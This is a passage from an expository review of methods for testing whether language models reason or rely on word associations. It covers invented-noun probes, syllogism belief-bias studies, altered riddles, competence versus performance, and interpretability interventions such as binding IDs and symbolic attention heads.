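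"Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" leads to the same conclusion, since the speaker must prefer wugs even though they are leafy vegetables. Linguists call the relation expressed by "although" concession.

Brubaker and colleagues tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On causal words such as "because", 13 of them scored at least five points above chance. On concession, all 17 were close to chance (50%), including the model that did best on the other types of sentence. That model, a version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained on the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 82% on sentences that give examples, such as "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice". Scores on a fourth type, about the order of events, are harder to interpret because a simple position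 rule does well on some of those sentences.

Some models scored below chance when "although" or "even though" began the sentence. A model that read "although" as "because" would conclude that someone who hates leafy vegetables and prefers wugs must not consider wugs leafy vegetables, and it would get the item wrong every time. An average near 50% may therefore combine this error on some items with correct answers on others. Brubaker and colleagues note that people also find concession relatively hard to process.

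The researchers then wrote similar sentences about real things, such as "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Larger models were generally more accurate on these sentences, whereas size had made no clear difference with invented nouns. Models still did worst on concession, especially those with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

A model can answer whether mangos are fruits without reading the mango sentence. Larger models probably just know more facts of this kind, so the result doesn't show that they understand "because" better in familiar contexts. The two versions have the same grammar, but only the invented one requires the model to use "because". A sentence that contradicts the facts, such as "Because I love fruits, I prefer kale to mangos", would distinguish the two explanations, since anyone who follows it has to conclude that kale is a fruit.

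### Believable, unbelievable and nonsense syllogisms

Research on syllogisms uses this kind of contradiction. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is actually true, so a tester can vary validity and truth separately and add a version with invented nouns.

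| Content | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. |
| Unbelievable | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |
| Nonsense | All daxes are feps. Wugs are daxes. So wugs are feps. | All daxes are feps. Wugs are feps. So wugs are daxes. |

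As in PrOntoQA, the nonsense version gives a baseline. If a model accepts invalid arguments 60% of the time when the conclusion is nonsense, 80% when it is believable and 40% when it is unbelievable, then a believable conclusion raises the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points and an unbelievable one lowers it by the same amount.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave all three versions to people and five models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. The models were Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all long superseded. The preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), gives more detail. The researchers wrote 12 groups of four arguments, with all four arguments in a group about the same three things, and then replaced the nouns with nonsense words. Each of the 625 human participants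 judged one syllogism.

People and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The most common problem was accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable, whether or not the argument was valid. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Unbelievable conclusions had a weaker effect, and the answers of most people and models then depended more on the logic.

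Nonsense words removed the influence of belief, and people and models leaned slightly towards answering "valid". Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 had a strong bias towards calling these arguments valid whatever their logic, while the PaLM models were fairly sensitive to the logic.

A simpler task in the same study is closer to the prindag probe. The model reads "If vuffs are smaller than feps, then feps are" and chooses between "smaller than vuffs" and "bigger than vuffs". Other versions use real things, with a premise that is either true or false, such as seas being smaller than puddles. People and models did well on all versions, and content had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the models were less confident when the right answer contradicted common beliefs. Prior knowledge can therefore influence a model without changing its answers, and a tester who looks only at accuracy on easy items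 will miss this.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect in models. The models may have copied human errors from their training text, or they may have learned that believable statements are usually a good guess about what comes next. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Later syllogism studies

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. They define belief bias as

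accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict.

The average bias was 10.8 points, but it was below 2 points for the four most accurate models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 100.0% where logic and belief agreed and 99.2% where they conflicted. It also gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions 99.2% of the time.

The average is probably too high, because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their published totals imply this mix of items:

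| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 18 | 20 |
| Unbelievable or nonsense | 58 | 64 |

Logic and belief agree in 82 items, of which 18 are valid and believable and 64 are invalid and unbelievable. A model that rejects every argument regardless of its content gets 64 of these 82 right (78%), but only 20 of the 78 items where logic and belief conflict (26%). This 52-point gap would be scored as belief bias, even though believability has no effect on the model's answers.

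Llama 3.2 3B had the largest reported bias, 46.9 points, and accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of them, along with many invalid ones, and had a bias of −13.7. Even if content had no effect on any of the models, their general tendencies to accept or reject arguments would produce an average bias of roughly 7 points, leaving about 4 points of the reported average that belief could explain. Consistency can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B gave matching answers to ordinary and nonsense versions 92.1% of the time, mainly because it rejected almost every argument.

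The organisers of SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition on syllogisms, avoided this problem with a balanced dataset. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the dataset has 960 syllogisms spread evenly over the four combinations of validity and believability, so a model that rejects everything has no measured bias. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a strong content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model. It also warns that the competition's combined score can penalise accurate systems too heavily on a small sample. When a system makes only a few errors, it is largely chance whether they fall on believable or unbelievable items.

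*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey of model weaknesses, still lists the content effect, but the best results on syllogisms suggest that the effect had become very small for them by late 2025. It may last longer on harder problems. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and must decide which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is about who may drink alcohol. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' performance also depended on the subject of the rule, and that their errors often looked like simply choosing the cards the rule mentions.

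## What a pass or a failure shows about reasoning

Suppose a model reads that a prindag is lighter than a fluberg and concludes that the prindag floats less. It may not know that lighter things tend to float more, or it may know this and answer wrongly for some other reason. A right answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have used the principle or may just associate the word "lighter" with "float more".

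A result favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. For a pass, the relevant ratio is

P(pass | model applies the principle) / P(pass | model uses a shortcut).

If a shortcut always gives the right answer, a model that uses it will pass at least as often as one that applies the principle, so a pass is no evidence for the principle over the shortcut. A control is useful when the two explanations predict different results on it.

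### Five explanations of a failure

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the principle | State the principle in the probe and see whether the score rises |
| The model knows the principle but doesn't apply it | Ask about the principle directly |
| A preference for one answer hides what the model can do | Score the "more" and "less" items separately |
| Something else about the task is too hard | Change the answer format, add worked examples or let the model reason first |
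| The label is wrong or unclear | Have several people answer the item |

Stating the principle can mislead a tester if the model just copies a word from it. RICA's main probes leave the principle out, but Zhou and colleagues added it to 60 handwritten statements in a side experiment. One of them says that A is glass, B is stone and glass is more transparent than stone, so A is ___ transparent than stone. RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ALBERT (a variant of BERT) scored almost 100% on such items. When the conclusion was "A is *not* ___ transparent than stone", they did worse than they had without any help, apparently because they copied "more" in both cases.

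The direct question can also mislead, because it tests a principle in isolation. *STaD* (2026) found that tests of isolated skills systematically overestimate how well models combine those skills. On one set of problems about dates and times, two small models scored almost the same (19.2 and 18.2), but the Llama model tended to need help with single skills, such as reading a date written in words, while the Granite model had trouble using several skills together. Similarly, a model that agrees that lighter things float better may fail a probe that combines this principle with a negation.

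Answer bias sometimes hides a real ability and sometimes hides nothing. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of 4 to 1,024 people through facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob". They then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. In a version with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 was right 70.9% of the time and answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only half of the questions. If *a* is its accuracy when the answer is "yes" and *b* its accuracy when the answer is "no", then

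(*a* + *b*)/2 = 0.709 and (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 = 0.78,

which gives *a* ≈ 99% and *b* ≈ 43%. GPT-4.1 therefore said "yes" 99% of the time when that was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. It was strongly biased, but the facts still made a large difference to its answers. On RICA, by contrast, the untrained RoBERTa models chose the positive word about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so there was no sign of an ability behind the bias.

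### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction too. Infants, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know that things fall. They still drop their toys, but poor control of their hands may be enough to explain that.

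Removing an obstacle can also help show that a failure reflects a lack of competence. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs but not the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

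Both patterns occur with invented nouns. The distractor failures on COMPS resemble the infants' behaviour, because they mostly disappeared in the original format once models received instructions and examples. The results on RICA's handwritten statements are closer to the case of Nim. The 2021 models stayed near 50% when common names replaced the invented ones, and after training on up to 100,000 generated statements. That is fairly good evidence that they lacked the ability, although most of them couldn't write out any reasoning before answering, which may have contributed to their failures.

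Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that a student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of nerves. They argue that researchers apply this distinction between performance and competence to language models almost only to explain away successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite errors of reading human-like tendencies into a model's output too easily and dismissing an ability because the model doesn't show it in a recognisably human way.

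### Task demands

A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability under test. If an arithmetic test presents a sum as a story, understanding the story is a task demand. Larger numbers are not, because they make the arithmetic itself harder. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares two pairs of methods that differ in their demands. In one pair, a model either writes an answer or chooses between given answers. In the other, researchers either ask a model to judge sentences or directly read the probabilities it assigns to them.

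The methods that demanded more of the models gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. So if a small model fails a written question about prindags and a large one passes, the small model may have learned more about floating than its score indicates. Comparing the two scores would then exaggerate the difference in what the models have learned.

A limit on computation can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation many times before it chooses a word. One test sentence is about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. Huginn favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A tester who stopped it early might have concluded that it lacked the principle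 that large things don't fit into small ones.

Reasoning in writing helped GPT-5.4 even more clearly on Jiang and Zhai's problems. Averaged over lines of 4 to 1,024 people, its accuracy was 77.1% without reasoning and 99.9% with high reasoning effort, so the lower score didn't mean that it was unable to solve these problems. With 2,048 people and high effort, it scored 94.0% on the original wording but only 65.0% on an equivalent one. Those longer problems also presented the facts differently, so length may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

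### Whether the test measures the principle

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if a benchmark's construct validity is low. A model can fail a prindag probe because of the task's other demands, even if it has the principle being tested, and it can pass by using a shortcut without having the principle.

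When two tests meant to measure the same ability give very different results, at least one of them probably doesn't measure it well. For example, the trained RoBERTa-large scored 87.0% on RICA's generated statements and 51.7% on the handwritten ones. These scores can't both be good measures of whether it could apply commonsense principles.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) makes a similar argument about tasks in constructed languages. Models had difficulty with these tasks despite doing well on standard benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, had scored 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. According to the paper, the more plausible explanation is that at least some of the benchmarks have weak construct validity. This may be right, but the gap alone doesn't show which test is flawed, because an unfamiliar language also adds demands of its own.

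### Four items that expose a word association

A model that only associates "lighter" with "float more" may pass without keeping track of which object is lighter. A test can pair each of the premises "A is lighter than B" and "A is heavier than B" with each of the conclusions "A floats more than B" and "B floats more than A." This separates the association from the principle that the lighter of two objects of the same size floats more.

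| Premise | Conclusion | Correct word | Answer from the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is lighter than B | A floats ___ than B | more | more |
| A is heavier than B | A floats ___ than B | less | less |
| A is lighter than B | B floats ___ than A | less | more |
| A is heavier than B | B floats ___ than A | more | less |

The answers in the last column follow the rule "lighter means more, heavier means less". This rule scores 100% on a test that always names A first in the conclusion, but only 50% across all four items.

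No other rule based on a single cue does better. Let *x* be 1 for "lighter" and −1 for "heavier", and let *y* be 1 if the conclusion names A first and −1 if it names B first. If 1 stands for "more" and −1 for "less", the correct answer is

*x* × *y*.

For either weight word, the correct answer is "more" with one order of the names and "less" with the other. A model that uses only the weight word or only the order therefore gets half of the four items right. To get all four right without guessing, it has to combine the two.

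A model that guesses gets all four right one time in 16, so a tester needs to test several principles or use several sets of nouns. RICA's handwritten set already guards against the association, because a model that ignores the order of the names scores only 33% on it.

A model that passes may still lack the knowledge its answers seem to require. The models tested in COMPS lacked that knowledge for about one in five of their right answers about wugs.

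### Deleting the premise

Another control is to delete the premise and leave only "so a prindag floats ___ than a fluberg". A model that still beats chance must be using some clue in the conclusion. A model can't beat chance this way on the four-item set, because deleting the premise leaves pairs of identical sentences with opposite answers, and a model that answers both the same way gets exactly one of each pair right.

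RICA's generated statements may not be so well balanced. They have about six variants per principle, which fits three orders of the names (the original, reversed in the premise, and reversed in the conclusion), each with and without "not". Most of the paper's examples for this set have a positive answer in the original wording, although one is that glass is *less* opaque than stone. When the original answer is "more", reversing the names in either the premise or the conclusion changes it to "less". The right answer is then "less" in two of the three orders, or "more" in two of the three if "not" is added. A model could therefore score 67% on these principles by ignoring the premise and answering "less" unless the conclusion contains "not". If nearly all the generated principles are of this kind, about 67% is a better baseline for the set than 50%. This strategy would then account for a good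 part of RoBERTa-large's improvement over guessing, though not for its full 87.0%.

Deleting the premise also deletes the word "lighter", so it can't show whether a model associates "lighter" with "float more". A better control for this keeps the premise but uses different invented nouns in it: "A dax is lighter than a wug, so a prindag floats ___ than a fluberg." The premise now gives no reason to choose "more" or "less". If a model still favours "more" after "lighter" and "less" after "heavier", it is responding to the words alone.

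*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) reports a related control on BERT. The model completed sentences such as "A robin is a ___" with one of nine categories and was right for 67.5% of 576 nouns. Accuracy fell to 30.6% when the researchers left only the noun and the gap, so BERT was using more than an association between the noun and its category. With plurals, the drop was smaller, from 44.1% on "robins are ___" to 39.8% without "are". BERT chose "bird" for "a robin" but "flowers" for "robins", and got both the singular and the plural right for only 36.6% of the nouns.

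### When a pattern is the principle

A model might get all four items right with any names because it has learned the pattern that the lighter thing floats more. It is debatable whether this pattern is still a shortcut or is the principle itself.

The pattern is arguably the principle, since it has the same content and applies to objects the model has never read about. Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that a model that looks up memorised sums isn't competent at addition, but one that has learned a general method is, even if people use a different method. They judge competence by how general and flexible the strategy is. People may also have learned from many examples that lighter things float better, and plenty of them couldn't explain why. Requiring a deeper understanding from the model would set a standard that many people would fail.

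A pass may not show reasoning about weight and floating, because the model may have learned a pattern that connects only a few words. A table with four rows and blank spaces for the names would pass the same four items. Someone who knows the principle can also answer questions the table doesn't cover. They can infer that a raft sits lower in the water when it carries a load, or that if one of two equally large objects sinks and the other floats, the one that sinks is heavier. They may also notice the exception that a small steel bolt sinks while a large log floats, even though the log is heavier.

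The disagreement is mostly about how widely a pattern must hold before it counts as the principle, and testers can measure part of this. Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it gets a problem right in every equivalent wording and at every size. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original problems correctly but got both wordings right on only 56.8%.

The results suggest that how well the models reason about order depends partly on the words used. GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% with "in front of" and "behind" but 70.9% with "left" and "right", although the underlying problems were identical. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with invented comparative words, so it could apply the pattern to unfamiliar vocabulary. But with invented words for directions, accuracy on the reworded problems was 54.6%, even though the prompt explained how the words were related.

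Jiang and Zhai's test also allows a shortcut. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one fact. If that fact puts Amy in front of someone, Amy must be at the front, so a model can ignore everyone else. A question about two people in the middle would prevent this. Jiang and Zhai accept that success is evidence of competence only for the cases they tested.

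It seems reasonable to call a pattern the principle if it also gives the right answers about consequences the model had no chance to practise, such as the loaded raft. Causal tests on a model's internals can add evidence about how it produces those answers.

### Whether pretraining teaches inference

A model might also have learned its commonsense facts by inference during training, for example by using "robins are birds" and "birds can fly" to conclude that robins can fly. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022) tested this in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?* by training a BERT model from scratch for a million steps and running an experiment every 50,000 steps.

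In each experiment, they inserted 20 premises into a batch of training text and let the model learn from that batch once. A typical premise was that a boat has a hull. They then measured how much this changed the probability of a conclusion, such as that a canoe has a hull:

log P(conclusion | model after the update) − log P(conclusion | model before the update).

The control was the same change measured for a wrong word from a related category. If BERT had been learning to make such inferences, the gap between the right word and the wrong one should have grown during training.

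In the final stages of BERT's training, learning that a boat has a hull raised the probability of the right word for a canoe no more than it raised the wrong word's. Learning that a canoe is a boat raised the wrong word's probability more. The wrong words had started with lower probabilities, which may have made them easier to raise, but a comparison of rankings also showed no clear difference. Porada and colleagues concluded that BERT had picked up this knowledge from words that occur together.

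The result is about how an early model acquired facts, not whether it could reason about facts it was given. After extra training on Leap-of-Thought, the same BERT model scored 89% on items where it had to combine a stated rule with an unstated category. Porada and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covered only one kind of inference and a single update each time. The result is weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are far larger and have had other kinds of training.

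### From prindags to everyday questions

Invented nouns remove misleading associations as well as helpful ones. Everyday questions often contain misleading associations, so a model that applies a principle to prindags may still fail to use it when familiar wording suggests a different answer. Two studies from 2026 tested this with ordinary words, using models weaker than the best public models of December 2026.

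In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a horse tied to a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away, because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. In the altered version, the food is 3 metres away, so the horse can simply walk to it.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
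|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. Memorization seems to be part of the reason. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the genuine version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one.

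These models surely contain the knowledge that a horse on a 5-metre rope can reach food 3 metres away, so they seem to have failed because they didn't apply it. Millière and Rathkopf describe similar interference, in which memorised answers disrupt a general method that a network has already learned. Memorisation doesn't always have this effect, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet their scores on the altered versions differed by more than 50 points.

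The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had memorised many of them. A person who has heard the riddle about the horse might also give the old answer without noticing that the distance had changed. People also had unlimited time, while the models answered without extended reasoning. A fairer test would compare people who know the original riddles with models that can reason before answering.

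*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions designed to be easy for people. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too, but the short distance suggests walking. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest score, 80.3%, and GPT-4o had one of the two lowest, 39.7%. Extended thinking added only about 3 points for both models that Tang tested with and without it, so lack of time to reason probably explains few of these errors.

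Tang's explanation is that the models know the car must be present but fail to activate this knowledge. This is plausible, but the main experiment doesn't include the obvious control of asking a model directly whether someone can return a rental car without bringing it.

Tang also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every run. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, this was 74.0%, so some of its right answers depended on luck. The paper describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would be three runs of 100 questions. The published percentages also fit three runs. Being right in every run is easier with three runs than with ten. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly would be right in all three runs 73% of the time, but in all ten only 35% of the time.

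All eight models got the same three questions wrong in every run. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but a bad answer key would have the same effect. For example, one BrainBench question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away, and the official answer is to sail because the boat has to be there. A sensible person might object that a boat in need of repair may not be able to sail. Tang reports no formal human baseline, so we can't tell from the scores whether people would agree with the official answers.

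## Evidence from inside the model

Two models can give the same answers to every question on a test but reach them in different ways. Li and Webb (2026) deliberately created such a case in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks, built like GPT-2, to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. With invented nouns as the tokens, a problem might give the example "wug dax wug" and then "fep blicket". The right continuation is "fep", because the example ends by repeating its first word. If the example were "wug dax dax", the right continuation would be "blicket".

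In some training sets, any word could appear in either role in the pattern. In others, half of the words appeared only in the first role and half only in the second. A model trained on this biased data doesn't have to compare the words in the example, because the last word alone reveals the pattern. Both kinds of model scored close to 100% on new problems like the ones they had trained on.

Li and Webb then changed the models' internal states in a way that should replace one pattern with the other, without changing any words. Models trained without the bias switched to the other pattern's answer 98% of the time, while models trained on fully biased data almost never did. Only the unbiased models seem to have represented the pattern separately from the words.

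Behaviour can also reveal the difference if the tester thinks of the right control. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, models with a 100-word vocabulary failed if their training data was fully biased and passed if it was unbiased.

### An intervention on a wug item

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text, and later layers build on these activations. Researchers can often work out from the activations what the text was about, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to answer. An intervention tests this by changing an activation partway through the calculation and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

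Take a distractor item in the style of COMPS: "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Can the wug fly?" The model has to keep track of which noun goes with which bird. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models do this by attaching matching internal labels, which they call binding IDs. The wug and the robin would share one label, and the dax and the penguin another. Each label is a list of numbers added to the representation of the word itself:

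activation of "robin" = *f*(robin) + *b*₁, and activation of "penguin" = *f*(penguin) + *b*₂.

An intervention on the wug item would go like this:

1. Run the model on the item. It should answer that the wug can fly and the dax can't.
2. Run it on many other items of the same form. Average the activations of the birds named first and of those named second, then subtract one average from the other. The differences between individual birds roughly cancel, which leaves *b*₂ − *b*₁.
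3. Return to the original item, add this difference to the activation of "robin" and subtract it from that of "penguin". The two birds have now exchanged labels.
4. Let the model finish and ask about both nouns. If it uses the labels, it should now answer that the dax can fly and the wug can't.

A model that simply favoured the first noun would not change its answers. Damage to the model might make it answer at random, but that would not consistently reverse both answers.

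Feng and Steinhardt ran this experiment on LLaMA-30b, an open model from 2023, using familiar names and countries. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name each person's city. As in COMPS, it had to combine a link stated in the text with a fact from its training. The table shows how often its answers matched the original text.

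| Labels exchanged | Prediction for the wug item | LLaMA-30b's accuracy on the cities |
|---|---|---|
| None | The wug can fly | 99–100% |
| Only those of the countries (or birds) | The dax can fly | 0–3% |
| Only those of the people (or invented nouns) | The dax can fly | 0–1% |
| Both | The wug can fly | 97–99% |
| None, but random numbers of the same overall size added | The wug can fly | 97–100% |

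This evidence is unusually clean because exchanging both sets of labels restored the original answers and random changes had almost no effect. The labels also seem fairly general. In texts with three people, labels estimated from the same task gave 88% accuracy, while labels from tasks about fruits and coloured shapes gave 80% and 71% (chance was 33%). However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

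*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that, across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, retrieval by position worked well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but became unreliable in the middle, where two other mechanisms provided a sharper signal. A probe with only two nouns has none in the middle, so its results may be of little help in predicting how a model would handle ten.

### Category membership or similarity

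Once a model has linked the wug to the robin, it still has to apply the robin's properties to the wug. It might do this because the wug belongs to the category, or because it represents the two similarly. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra tested both explanations in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They used familiar nouns and an invented property, as in "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?"

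For each category, the researchers chose half of the non-members for their similarity to the category. For birds, the similar non-members included bees and gazelles, and the dissimilar ones included cabinets. The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, all trained to follow instructions.

The models' answers matched category membership 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 for a measure based on people's judgements and 0.26 to 0.42 for one based on how words are used. Members tend to resemble their category more than non-members do, so some correlation would appear even if a model used only membership. But the models were also more likely to say "yes" to typical members than to unusual ones, which membership alone can't explain.

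For the causal test, the researchers trained a search procedure to find the part of the activations that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". They then copied that part from one question into another, overwriting the original. Copying it from a question about birds and orchids into one about birds and robins should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

The best interventions had the predicted effect in 80–90% of cases. Rodriguez and colleagues then tried the same interventions on questions where the two explanations disagree, which involved unusual members such as penguins and similar non-members such as bees. The success rate fell to 63–67% with the measure based on people's judgements, but only to 81–85% with the other measure. They conclude that the models' representations of membership and similarity are entangled.

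Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, which is that the models would have got some of these harder questions wrong even without any intervention. Such errors also lower the score, because it counts how often the answer fits a rule based purely on membership. Either way, the models weren't applying a rule that treats every member of a category alike, and people don't either. In 1998 experiments that the paper cites, people were more willing to extend a property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

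Models can also form such categories from invented material. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) added sentences about eight made-up entities to the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The sentences never named the categories, which were defined only by shared properties. When the models learned a new property of one entity, they extended it more to entities in the same category than to those outside it. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. In OLMo 2 1B, the similarities between activations were enough to reconstruct the whole tree of categories. However, the researchers changed the training text but not the activations, so the reconstructed tree doesn't show that the model used those similarities to answer.

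### Replacing words with roles

An invented noun is supposed to make a model treat a word as a placeholder, like the letter *x* in algebra. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for such placeholders in Llama 3 70B. Its problems used the same kind of patterns as the later study by Li and Webb, with two complete examples before the one to finish, and the model got 95% of them right.

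The researchers focused on attention heads, components that move information from one token's position to another's. They found three groups:

- Heads in early layers compare the words within each example and represent each word by its role, such as "same as the first".
- Heads in middle layers use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
- Heads in late layers find the actual word with that role.

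To test this, Yang and colleagues prepared pairs of problems in which the same word ended each example but played a different role. Copying the outputs of early or middle heads from one problem to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other role. When they disabled the most important heads in any of the groups, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all the heads were disabled.

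The roles weren't perfectly abstract, since the early and middle heads also carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why the content of a problem affects models' reasoning. It might also contribute to familiarity gaps, though nobody seems to have tested that.

Training data seems to strongly affect whether a model develops such roles. In Li and Webb's small models with a 100-word vocabulary, the intervention switched only 5% of answers after training on two patterns but 95% after training on ten. This share also rose sharply with much longer training. Even a network without attention heads reached 100% when it had a large vocabulary. This fits the RICA result that BERT did better after training with more sets of invented names.

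The small models developed heads like the early ones in Llama, but used a different method to apply the pattern to new words. So two models that both represent roles may use them differently.

### Syllogisms with letters and with real words

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) traces how GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model gave the correct answer, "C", a higher probability than "B" on 67% of such items.

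Some of the model's attention heads first favour "B", which repeats the first premise. Another head then suppresses "B" because it has appeared twice, and later heads copy "C" into the answer. Kim and colleagues call this error correction and note that it differs from how a human expert would apply a rule of logic.

The mechanism could even be a shortcut. "All A are B. All C are B" also repeats "B", but it doesn't follow that all A are C. A model that only suppresses the repeated word might still answer "C". Kim and colleagues tested the mechanism on 15 valid forms of syllogism and no invalid ones, so their results can't show whether it distinguishes between the two.

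They then replaced the letters with real words. Disabling the heads they had identified hurt performance with both letters and words, so the model needed those heads in both cases. Keeping only those heads active preserved performance with letters. With words, it largely restored performance when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans", but not when they were false, as in "All people are blond", so other heads must contribute when the words have meanings.

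Another test replaced only the subject, the "A" in the argument, which shouldn't affect the choice between "B" and "C". With letters, the model's average preference for the right answer didn't change. With real words, it fell by 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, about three times its original size, so on average the model preferred the wrong answer. The effect varied greatly between items, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

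In this study, meaningful words often made the task harder. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed every syllogism written with letters, but only 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. Single letters are simpler to process than invented nouns, so nouns like "prindag" might not have the same advantage over meaningful words.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a likely reason why plausibility interferes with larger models' judgements of validity. They computed a "validity" direction as the difference between a model's average activations when it judged arguments valid and when it judged them invalid. They computed a "plausibility" direction in the same way, using the model's judgements of whether statements were true. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between the two directions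 was 0.53 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could make it call an invalid argument valid.

Without written reasoning, the resulting belief bias was 35 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and 21 for Qwen3-14B. It fell to 10 and 1 when the models wrote out their reasoning. The representations still overlapped, so an overlap inside a model doesn't necessarily lead to many wrong answers.

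### Removing a logical subspace

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) tested whether a small part of a model's activations is specific to logic. They used Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B without extended reasoning, both weaker than the best public models of December 2026. In a typical item, the premises were that if the desk is cool, then it is pink, and that the desk is pink. The model had to judge whether it follows that the desk is cool (it doesn't).

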